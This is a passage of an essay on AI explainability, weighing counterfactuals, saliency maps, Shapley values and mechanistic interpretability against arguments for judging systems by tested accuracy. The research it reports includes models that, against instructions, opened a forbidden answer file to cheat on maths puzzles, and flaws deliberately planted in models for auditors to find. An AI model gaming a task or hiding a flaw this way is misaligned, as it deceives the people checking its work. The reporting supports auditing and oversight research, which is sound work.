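The nearer counterfactual changes only the missed payment. Clearing the debt alone would leave her risk at 25%, so the bank would refuse her again. Without knowing this, she might have paid off the debt first, because her Shapley values attribute more than a third of the extra risk to it. She can't undo a missed payment, but if she never missed one, she knows which record to challenge.

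Rudin objected to counterfactuals because the lender does not know which change would be easiest for the applicant. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving her several and letting her choose. That helps when there are several routes to approval, but in this example both routes require a clean payment record. Their method also treats the inputs as independent, so it might propose a higher income without accounting for how a new job would shorten the applicant's time with her employer. They accept this because a realistic model of how such facts affect one another is hard to build and explain, and because someone checking her file for errors doesn't need one.

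### Saliency maps

Counterfactuals work poorly for images. A program can often change a network's answer by altering many pixels too slightly for anyone to see, and a picture that looks identical to the original doesn't help people understand the decision. Researchers more often use saliency maps for images.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute one by asking how much the score for a label, such as "dog", would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Close to a given image I₀, they approximate the score S with a linear formula:

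S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each number in w is the slope of the score with respect to one pixel. The map shows the absolute value of each slope, or the largest absolute value among the three colour channels if the image is in colour. A computer gets all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses, so a map takes almost no time. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes another method, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the network's output changes.

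The maps do contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a competition, although their network was trained only on labels, without object outlines. Their error rate was 46.4%, well above the winner's 29.9% but below the 50.0% of their own entry a year earlier, which was trained on images with the objects marked. But a map shows only location, which is why Rudin could display nearly identical maps for a husky and a flute.

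### Useful simplifications

Rudin's central objection to LIME, SHAP and saliency maps is that an explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong somewhere. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that such explanations are inaccurate but denies that this disqualifies them, since scientists also simplify on purpose. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is false of every real gas, yet it helps people understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference abstract, argues that when an explanation method works well, its simple model is an idealized picture of the black box. The model succeeds if it puts the people concerned in a position to understand the decision.

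Some simplifications do mislead, as Sullivan (2024) recognises in *SIDEs*, an otherwise sympathetic discussion. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, assumed nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. *SIDEs* reports that the institute later dropped the assumption because it shifted too much blame from motorways to farms. The gas law is no more literally true than the nitrogen model, so the difference between them cannot be accuracy alone.

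In the loan example, the Shapley values simplify the model by spreading the extra risk from the combination over the two problems. This does no harm if the applicant wants to know which problem counted for more, because the missed payment adds more risk than the debt whether each is counted first (15 points against 5) or second (30 against 20). It misleads her if she wants to know whether a clean record would have got her the loan. Fleisher's reply therefore defeats the claim that any inaccuracy ruins an explanation, but a bank that relies on this reply has to show that its simplification doesn't distort the answer to the applicant's question. Physicists know when a gas is too dense for the ideal gas law, but the applicant doesn't know enough about the bank's model to tell when the simplification will mislead her.

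### Reasons to keep looking

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answer seven common criticisms of explanation methods. They admit that the methods can be unreliable and that users misread them, but reply that every technology can fail. Many researchers misunderstand p-values, the standard measure of statistical significance, they argue, but nobody thinks this is a good reason to abandon significance testing. Their remedy is to train users, and European rules on medical devices already regulate such training.

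They also think that some of the criticism applies mainly to images. If a map highlights a kidney on a scan, the doctor cannot tell whether the network recognised a kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. But each entry in a health record has a plain meaning, so a doctor who learns that a prediction rested on a patient's weight and blood glucose can judge whether that makes sense and compare it with her other evidence. Explanations may also help developers, who could discard a medically implausible model before paying for a clinical trial.

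Cinà and colleagues conclude that there is "no decisive argument to abandon the search" for better methods. This supports further research, but it does not show that a hospital should rely on the methods available today. They also concede a good deal to Rudin by recommending a simple, readable model whenever one is possible. One weakness of the comparison with p-values is that a p-value has an exact definition that a course can teach, whereas even an expert cannot tell from a single Shapley value how the model would treat a slightly different patient.

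### Explanations with instructions

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, try to supply that missing information. They want providers to attach a card to each explanation stating which conclusions it supports, so that users no longer have to know this themselves.

They imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and learns that she would get a loan if she had $14,000 in it. She plans to raise her income a little and save for two years. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earning more, and that having more than $14,000 will do no harm. With a complicated model, any of these assumptions may be false even though the counterfactual is true, and she has no way to find out.

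In their sample card, for a model trained on German credit data, they advise a refused applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. They add that any larger sum will also work as long as he does not open a checking account, that his housing makes no difference, and that a change in his job or number of dependants might alter the result. To write such a card, the bank has to test the model around the suggested change to find out how far the advice holds. Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about the model's behaviour if it holds only at a single point, and not across a region around that point or around the applicant.

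A card for SHAP is harder to write. Suppose a doctor uses software that predicts heart disease. She sees a chart in which older patients have higher Shapley values for age, and infers that the model would give her 43-year-old patient a higher risk if he were older. In one case the researchers examined, the Shapley values rose with age among similar patients, but the predicted risk fell when they raised only the patient's age, because age also affected the contributions assigned to other inputs. The card therefore adds two lines to the chart, which show the largest and smallest changes in prediction when the software varies age for the patient and his 50 nearest neighbours. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not draw conclusions about age from the chart.

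Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards prevent misunderstandings, and they admit that the SHAP card is rather technical. Their sample loan card is based on a decision tree, which sorts applicants by simple thresholds, so the limits of the advice are easy to find. A bank with a large neural network would have to search for those limits, and might find that its advice holds only within a tiny range. An accurate card would then include a warning not to rely on the advice, so the applicant would still not know what to do.

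## The view that neural networks can be deciphered, and how far that has got

A bank can submit altered applications to find out where its network's advice stops holding, but this doesn't show why it stops there. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the reason inside the network. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), the best-known statement of their hopes, treats opacity as a gap in knowledge that science can close. Amodei compares the goal to an MRI scan and expects that within five to ten years people will be able to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

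Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, contributed a great deal to the research programme. He often says that networks are grown more than they are built. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but nobody designs the mechanisms that result. He therefore wants researchers to study networks the way biologists study living things. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Nick Cammarata and other colleagues at OpenAI made specific, testable claims about networks.

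Amodei also has practical reasons for wanting to understand AI models. The law requires lenders to explain some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, so they can't use opaque models for those. In finance or safety-critical settings, even a few mistakes could do a lot of harm. He also worries that AI is improving faster than people's understanding of it. Anthropic says it aims for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

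### Neurons and superposition

Neurons are the units that make up a network's layers, and a neuron's activation is the number it passes on for a given input. The simplest way to study a neuron is to run many inputs through the network, collect the ones that produce the highest activations, and look for what they have in common. Early work on image networks found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars. Researchers also found that a car neuron's activation depended partly on whether wheel neurons were active below the car. They call a group of connected parts like this a circuit.

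Language models were harder to decipher. Amodei recalls that the vast majority of their neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Their leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Someone who studied neuron 1 alone would see it fire for both cats and chairs and be unable to explain why.

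This arrangement has no benefit with three neurons, but a hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs, so they could store thousands of concepts instead of a hundred. However, concepts can interfere. All three neurons fire if a text mentions both a cat and a chair, but they also all fire if it mentions a cat and bread. The arrangement works only if most concepts rarely occur together.

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is a theory about its cause. A neuron might also look incoherent because nobody has noticed what the inputs that activate it have in common, a possibility that became important in 2026.

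### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, researchers need to find the combinations. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It takes the list x of activations in one layer and computes a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero. Each entry is the strength of one "feature", meaning one candidate concept. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

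f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W, D, b and c are parameters, and each column of D records which combination of neurons stands for one feature. Training adjusts the parameters to make this loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term measures how inaccurately the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The second adds a penalty of λ for every unit of feature strength, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time.

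In the three-neuron example, a text about a cat gives the activations (1, 1, 0). An autoencoder with one feature per neuron would need two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with a feature for "neurons 1 and 2 together" would need only that feature. If every feature's combination has length 1, its strength would be 1.41 and the penalty 1.41λ. Both autoencoders rebuild the activations exactly, so the second has the lower loss. An autoencoder can find such a feature without being told about cats, and a person or another language model names it afterwards by reading the passages on which it is strongest.

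Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Some were quite subtle. The method has found, for example, a feature for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

An autoencoder is also a simplified stand-in for the network, so Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations partly applies to it. Its list of features leaves out whatever it fails to rebuild, which could matter to a decision. *Astral Codex Ten* reports two further disappointments from 2024 and 2025. Different teams that mapped the same model got different features, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might, on closer inspection, respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text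 with no logical connection to religion.

### Switching parts off and turning them up

A feature that is active whenever a text mentions missed payments may have no effect on the network's answer. To test whether it does, researchers change the feature and check whether the output changes. Emmanuel Ameisen, an Anthropic researcher interviewed in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, compares this to studying a mouse. Researchers see which part of the model becomes active, turn it off, and check whether the model stops doing what they thought that part did.

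Researchers can also amplify part of a network. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This showed that the feature affected what the model wrote, which a list of passages that activate the feature could not have proved.

When a researcher switches off a part and nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the part may be irrelevant or other parts may be doing the same job. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a language model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed. A bank that switched off one neuron related to ethnicity and saw the same refusals would therefore learn very little about whether ethnicity affected them.

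### Tracing one prompt

An attribution graph combines these methods to show how a model reached one answer. Researchers replace the model's neurons with features, run a single prompt, and draw a point for each active feature. Then they calculate how much each feature contributed to the ones after it, and draw the larger contributions as arrows. Most graphs need a lot of pruning before a person can read them.

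Amodei describes what happens when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Dallas" activates a Dallas feature. A circuit for location then activates a feature for Texas, which the question never mentions. The Texas feature and the feature for "capital" together activate "Austin", which the model gives as its answer. The model therefore takes an intermediate step rather than simply repeating a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

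Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for "Austin" is 10, of which 5 comes from the Texas feature, 3 from the "capital" feature, and 2 from activity that the features don't capture. A graph with arrows of 5 and 3 would leave a fifth of the score unexplained. Researchers can test the graph by replacing the Texas feature with one for California. If the graph is right, the model should then answer "Sacramento".

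Such a graph comes much closer than a Shapley value to explaining how a decision was made, because it includes steps that don't appear in the input. A graph of the loan model might show that the network used an applicant's postcode and first name to estimate her ethnicity, and then used that estimate in its decision. But each graph covers one prompt, and Anthropic's researchers found their graphs informative on only a minority of the prompts they tried in 2025. Amodei wrote that people had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

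### Looking for planted flaws

Amodei admits there is a gap between having a map of a model and being able to do something useful with it. To see whether interpretability tools help, Anthropic had one team deliberately train a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Other teams then tried to find the flaw. Several succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively.

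The exercise shows that people can sometimes find a hidden flaw in a language model, and that examining the model's internals can help. It is weaker evidence about models that nobody has tampered with, because the teams knew there was a flaw to find, whereas an auditor at a bank would not know whether the model had one. A team's success with a tool also does not show that it would have failed without the tool.

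Autoencoders did less well when researchers compared them with simpler methods, such as linear probes. To make a probe, a researcher averages the network's activations on examples of, say, harmful requests, then checks whether new requests produce similar activations. Unlike an autoencoder, a probe finds only what the researcher is already looking for. But *Astral Codex Ten* reports that feature maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical work such as detecting lies. Google DeepMind's researchers also reported negative results for autoencoders in 2025.

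Other researchers found that an autoencoder can score well on common measures of quality even when the network it describes has had no training. An untrained network's parameters are random, so it has learned nothing. If its features can still score well, then a good score for a trained network's features is poor evidence that they reflect what that network learned.

Researchers still disagree about how well autoencoders can steer a model's behaviour. One paper reported that simple baselines beat them, and another replied that autoencoders can outperform the baselines. A rap song about the dispute, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), has a verse against each side.

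### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been solving the wrong problem. If most neurons make sense on their own, researchers do not need autoencoders to untangle them. His evidence begins with a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He had helped to make it a standard example of a polysemantic neuron, but now argues that he and his colleagues misread it.

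When he looked at the images again, he saw that the cats and the cars shared a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that it responds to V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. The V-shape description covers cases that "cats and cars" doesn't, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the neuron still responds to both cats and cars, so a developer couldn't rely on it to tell whether the network had seen a cat.

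Cammarata also re-examined the example that first persuaded researchers of superposition. The same network seemed to store a car feature across several neurons for dogs, for later layers to retrieve. He now reports that no later part of the network retrieves it. To his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit of that kind.

His retraining experiments are stronger evidence, because they change the network instead of only reinterpreting it. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. He improved the network's architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to the theory of superposition, a network with too few neurons should use the same neurons for unrelated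 things. His smaller networks instead had neurons for broader categories, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata uses what he calls recursive generalization to explain other neurons that still seem to have several functions. During training, a neuron can come to detect something related to what it already detects, and then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense to someone who has followed the training, but the neuron might seem arbitrary to anyone who saw only the finished version.

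In other cases the research tools were at fault. A neuron for the Titanic often detected that the word "boat" was about to come next, but it seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool looked only at earlier words. The newsletter thezvi quotes another of his examples, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them.

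Such stories are risky because a clever person can find something in common between almost any set of things after the fact. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay from Hyperdimensional, unintentionally shows how easy this is. It describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and then reveals that Italy produces them all. A description of that kind is useful only if it predicts new cases. If the "Italy" neuron did not respond to Italian shoes, that would be evidence against the description.

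### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's most quoted figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. A neuron's activation in such a model can be positive or negative, and he treats these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

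Commentators naturally put the two figures side by side, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Year | Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that were interpretable on the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with just one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

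The middle row, from Hindustan Times, is the most helpful because GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026. The rise from 1.7% to 70% must therefore come from better tools and a different idea of what counts as understanding a neuron. Nobody has published how much each contributed. The last row also uses a different model, and it counts poles instead of neurons. A neuron that detects sharp shapes at one pole and legal terms at the other would have two clean poles, even though the two are unrelated.

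Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on his choices, including how far down the list of weaker activations he looks and whether he counts, for example, closely related idioms in two languages as one thing. About 97% of the neurons he has examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but he calls those samples relatively small. He thinks a single score is not very important and says he included one because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

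### Objections from other researchers

Some people praised the essay extravagantly, including an OpenAI employee who thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Many specialists were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he finds Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

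Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports two harsher verdicts on the Goodfire researcher's essay. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

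Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because they refer to different things. Cammarata counts the neurons whose main function he can name. Hilton estimates how much of the model's workings anyone understands, including why the neurons fire when they do and what they produce together. Someone could name nearly every part of a car engine without being able to say why the car won't start. Hilton's estimate is informal, since there is no agreed way to measure how much of a network people understand.

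Potts's criticism fits the original essay's evidence on language models, which came from a preliminary audit, but not the retraining of InceptionV1, which was an experiment. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He has acknowledged that some enthusiasts took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Independent tests are especially important because Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, has a commercial interest in the answer.

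### Descriptions that make predictions

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. Its five authors, all from Goodfire, include Cammarata. The paper studies a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's layers contain many small subnetworks called experts, and only a few of them process each token (a word or part of a word).

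Researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert subnetworks to zero on every pass. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Being able to concentrate on the strongest activations would make the model easier to decipher. The researchers also found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the others, although some are "genuinely polysemantic".

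The researchers then tested whether descriptions of neurons predict how the neurons behave. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off, which made the original model's predictions worse. They then replaced the neuron's activations with ones simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the most damage that such a simulation could repair. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

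These tests address the worry about clever stories much better than the original essay did, because a description that merely sounded good would not repair the model. The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the random text used for comparison has nothing to do with a given neuron's subject. The description "boats" might pass that test even if the neuron responded only to shipwrecks.

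Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for the general idea. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron fires for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the word "John" in both cases. An automated description based only on when the neuron fires had not mentioned the name.

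### Larger models need more neurons

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied to the claim about sparsity by testing it on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000.

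The number of neuron activations is what matters to someone who has to read the result. The largest Gemma model would use about 143 million of them to process a 500-token loan application. The group also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. When they included it, the same model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If they ranked all the neurons together, it could stay within the same loss with 12%.

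The group's figures measure predicting text in general, and tracing a single answer may take far fewer neurons. The group credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. The group's post does not test the 90% claim, because it measures how many neurons a model needs and not what the neurons mean. The group plans a labelling study to test the claim.

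testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different problem. A neuron's description may be accurate for ordinary text and fail on something unusual, and the unusual cases are the ones people most need to predict. The post suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts that people have written to get round a model's safeguards. If the descriptions hold up only on familiar text, they have the same weakness as a model that does well on test patients from its own hospital.

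### Why understanding most of a network is not enough

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a bank's network discriminates by ethnicity, and researchers can name the main job of 96% of its neuron poles. If the network has two million neurons, it has four million poles, which leaves 160,000 whose main job researchers can't name, and a handful of those might be enough to cause discrimination.

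Even labelling every neuron would not settle whether a network does harm, because harmless parts can combine to do harm. One neuron might respond to certain postcodes and another to certain first names, both clearly labelled and both with legitimate uses for a bank. If a later layer lowers an applicant's score only when both fire, the network may be treating one ethnic group worse even though no neuron stands for ethnicity. Nanda gives a more fanciful example, reported in Hindustan Times, of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A thousand neurons form nearly half a million pairs, and far more groups of three or more.

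The sparsity results don't rule out a rare mechanism either. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over a lot of text. If deleting the weak activations doubled the model's loss on one passage in 10,000 and changed nothing else, the average would rise by only 0.01%. A mechanism that mattered only for a rare kind of applicant could therefore disappear from the researchers' simplified model without their noticing.

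Some researchers also doubt that any list of a network's parts, however long, would describe it completely. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that a network's basic variables might not correspond to anything people find meaningful, even if the theory of superposition is correct. Olah himself has raised the possibility that much of what networks contain is "effectively unobservable dark matter".

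Researchers can prove that a mechanism is present even if 99% of the network remains unexplained. If they find a circuit that infers ethnicity, switch it off, and see refused applicants approved, the regulator has strong evidence of discrimination. Showing that a network has no harmful mechanism is much harder, because researchers would have to show that they had not missed anything important. Partial understanding is therefore already useful for challenging a system, but much less useful for certifying that it is safe.

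The same applies to knowledge that developers try to remove from a model. In their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seem to have hidden the information instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. A developer who only asked the model questions might have concluded that it had forgotten the information. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, but as detectors of harmful text they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

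### Early uses

Developers can make some use of a model's internals without fully understanding them. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026) that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible problems before an answer reaches the user. These probes don't explain why the model gave that answer.

Booth also describes a method that Goodfire announced in November 2026, which uses probes during training. In one experiment, researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, so the models learned to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire's method uses a probe to penalise the model for this, and the company says it sharply reduces cheating.

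In early tests, the same approach discouraged medical-image models from relying on misleading clues, such as the word "portable" on the chest x-rays in Rudin's example. But developers can only penalise a clue they already know about and have a probe for, so the pneumonia researchers could not have used the method to find out which other patients their network rated wrongly. Goodfire has so far tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones.

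### What would settle the question

Hospitals know roughly how often a scan misses a tumour, because they can compare scans with what surgeons and pathologists find later. Nobody has comparable figures for Amodei's "MRI for AI". A larger version of Anthropic's exercise could provide them. A regulator might commission a hundred loan models, some with a hidden flaw and some without, and give them to auditors without saying which are which. The flaws should be ones that ordinary testing misses, and at least some should have arisen by accident during training, as the asthma rule did.

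Half the auditors would have interpretability tools, and the other half could only examine the training data and submit applications. If those with the tools found many more of the flaws, the regulator would have a reason to require such inspections. Even if auditors with the tools found all of 60 hidden flaws, the regulator could be 95% confident only that the tools miss fewer than about one in twenty flaws of that kind. Results on the models without flaws would matter as much, because an auditor who reports discrimination in every model does not help the bank or its applicants.

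To test an explanation of a single refusal, researchers would have to write down which mechanisms produced the applicant's score and predict how it would change if they switched each one off. They would then check those predictions, on unusual applicants as well as typical ones, and report how much of the score the mechanisms left unexplained. If the unexplained part were large enough to change the refusal to an approval, the bank still couldn't tell the applicant why it had refused her.

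## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation

Some people think it matters less than it seems if a bank cannot say why its network refused an applicant. They argue that applicants and patients are safe when there is good evidence that a system makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives, and that people can count its mistakes without understanding how it works. Most of the argument concerns medicine, where doctors have always used some treatments they could not explain.

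### Treatments that nobody could explain

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case for this view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though why it works is still uncertain. According to *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), if a doctor may prescribe a drug without knowing why it harms some patients and not others, it seems she may also rely on a generally reliable AI system that she doesn't understand. The paper then objects that medicine also involves relations between people, but this objection concerns what doctors owe patients, not accuracy.

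London argues that engineers can justify every beam in a bridge because they know nearly all the causes that matter to it, while medical knowledge of causes is full of gaps. A convincing medical theory can therefore be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers also hoped that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would prevent lung cancer, but they stopped one large trial early because the people taking the supplements had higher rates of lung cancer and death than the control group.

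Readable models have this problem too, because they also learn correlations. London mentions a model that treats a negative cocaine test as a sign that a patient will be readmitted to hospital. A doctor who can see the weight the model gives that test still doesn't know what causes readmission, but may be tempted to act as if she did. In the pneumonia case, London likewise thinks the model was right about who died under the usual care, and that the danger was in using it for a decision nobody had tested.

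London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless they offer some benefit that makes up for any extra errors. He would have regulators approve medical AI systems for particular uses, much as they approve drugs. Developers would test each system on data from several places and compare it with ordinary care in a trial that measures what happens to patients. Hospitals would then keep checking the system and use it only for the tasks on which it had passed.

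The comparison with drugs is limited because a trial of one version of a model in one hospital is weaker evidence about the next version or another hospital than a drug trial would be. An aspirin tablet has the same composition in every hospital and every year, but a developer can update a model every month, and the model's inputs depend on local scanners, forms and habits.

### Reliability without understanding

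Most people trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, because its readings agree with those of other thermometers. Philosophers call the general idea reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* discusses it as an alternative to both explanation methods and readable models. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. They would judge a system by how well developers have checked it, whether it withstands small changes in its inputs, what experts know about the field, and how it has performed. They add that a doctor with good reason to believe a system's output may still have ethical reasons not to act on it.

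In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan asks what people want interpretability for and argues that they can usually achieve those purposes in other ways. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes two of them. According to the paper, doctors need to follow a system's reasoning to tell whether bias has distorted its output and to rationally settle any disagreement they have with it.

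To check for bias, Krishnan suggests examining the training data and the results. A regulator can compare how often a bank refuses equally creditworthy people from different groups without examining how the model works. A doctor who disagrees with a system can compare their track records. Suppose the system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of cases and the doctor in 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the system will be right and the doctor wrong in 18, and the doctor will be right and the system wrong in 8. The system is right in about 70% of these 26 disagreements, so the doctor has a reason to defer to it even if she knows nothing about how it works. But she can't tell from the track records which eight cases she should have decided herself. If she knows something that the system couldn't take into account, the averages are a poor guide to that case.

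Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam came to a similar conclusion in 2021, in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They accept that explanation methods can help developers understand roughly how a model behaves, but deny that the methods can reassure a doctor about an individual patient. A doctor looking at a heat map has to guess what the network detected, and she is likely to guess something that makes medical sense. They recommend thorough testing, including in hospitals that did not supply the training data, as a more direct way to ensure that a system is safe.

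### Do people explain themselves any better?

A loan officer who turns an applicant down can say that her income looked unstable, but nobody can check whether that was his real reason, and he may not know himself. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are.

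The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the classic evidence in 1977 that people often don't know why they make the choices they do. *The limits of introspection* describes an experiment in which people studied a list of words, some chosen to make them think of Tide, and then had to name a detergent. Asked why they chose Tide, people said that they loved the colour of the box or that their mothers used it. Even after the researchers explained the experiment, only a third accepted that the words might have influenced them. In another experiment, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

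Lumen Learning's *Pitfalls to Problem Solving* describes a more recent experiment, with 120 students. Each student looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the student had chosen it, but sometimes used sleight of hand to substitute the other one. The students noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

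These experiments show that people can sincerely give false reasons, but not that they usually do. The choices were trivial, and some of the options were identical, so people had no good reasons to report. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues studied choices more like a loan officer's, in which people weigh several features of each option, such as homes to rent. In five studies, they inferred from people's choices how each person was deciding and compared this with what the person said. Accuracy varied a lot, but many people described their process very accurately, and participants did better than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

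Zerilli and colleagues still want AI systems to be explained, but in the way people explain themselves to each other, in terms of beliefs and aims. They take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes such explanations from those about how something is designed or what it is physically made of. For example, we can explain a chess program's move by saying that it wanted to protect its queen, without mentioning its code. For a loan model, the equivalent would be a feature attribution or a counterfactual, so here they agree with the defenders of post-hoc explanation. In a later paper, Zerilli says such explanations will often be enough, but also considers when people need deeper ones.

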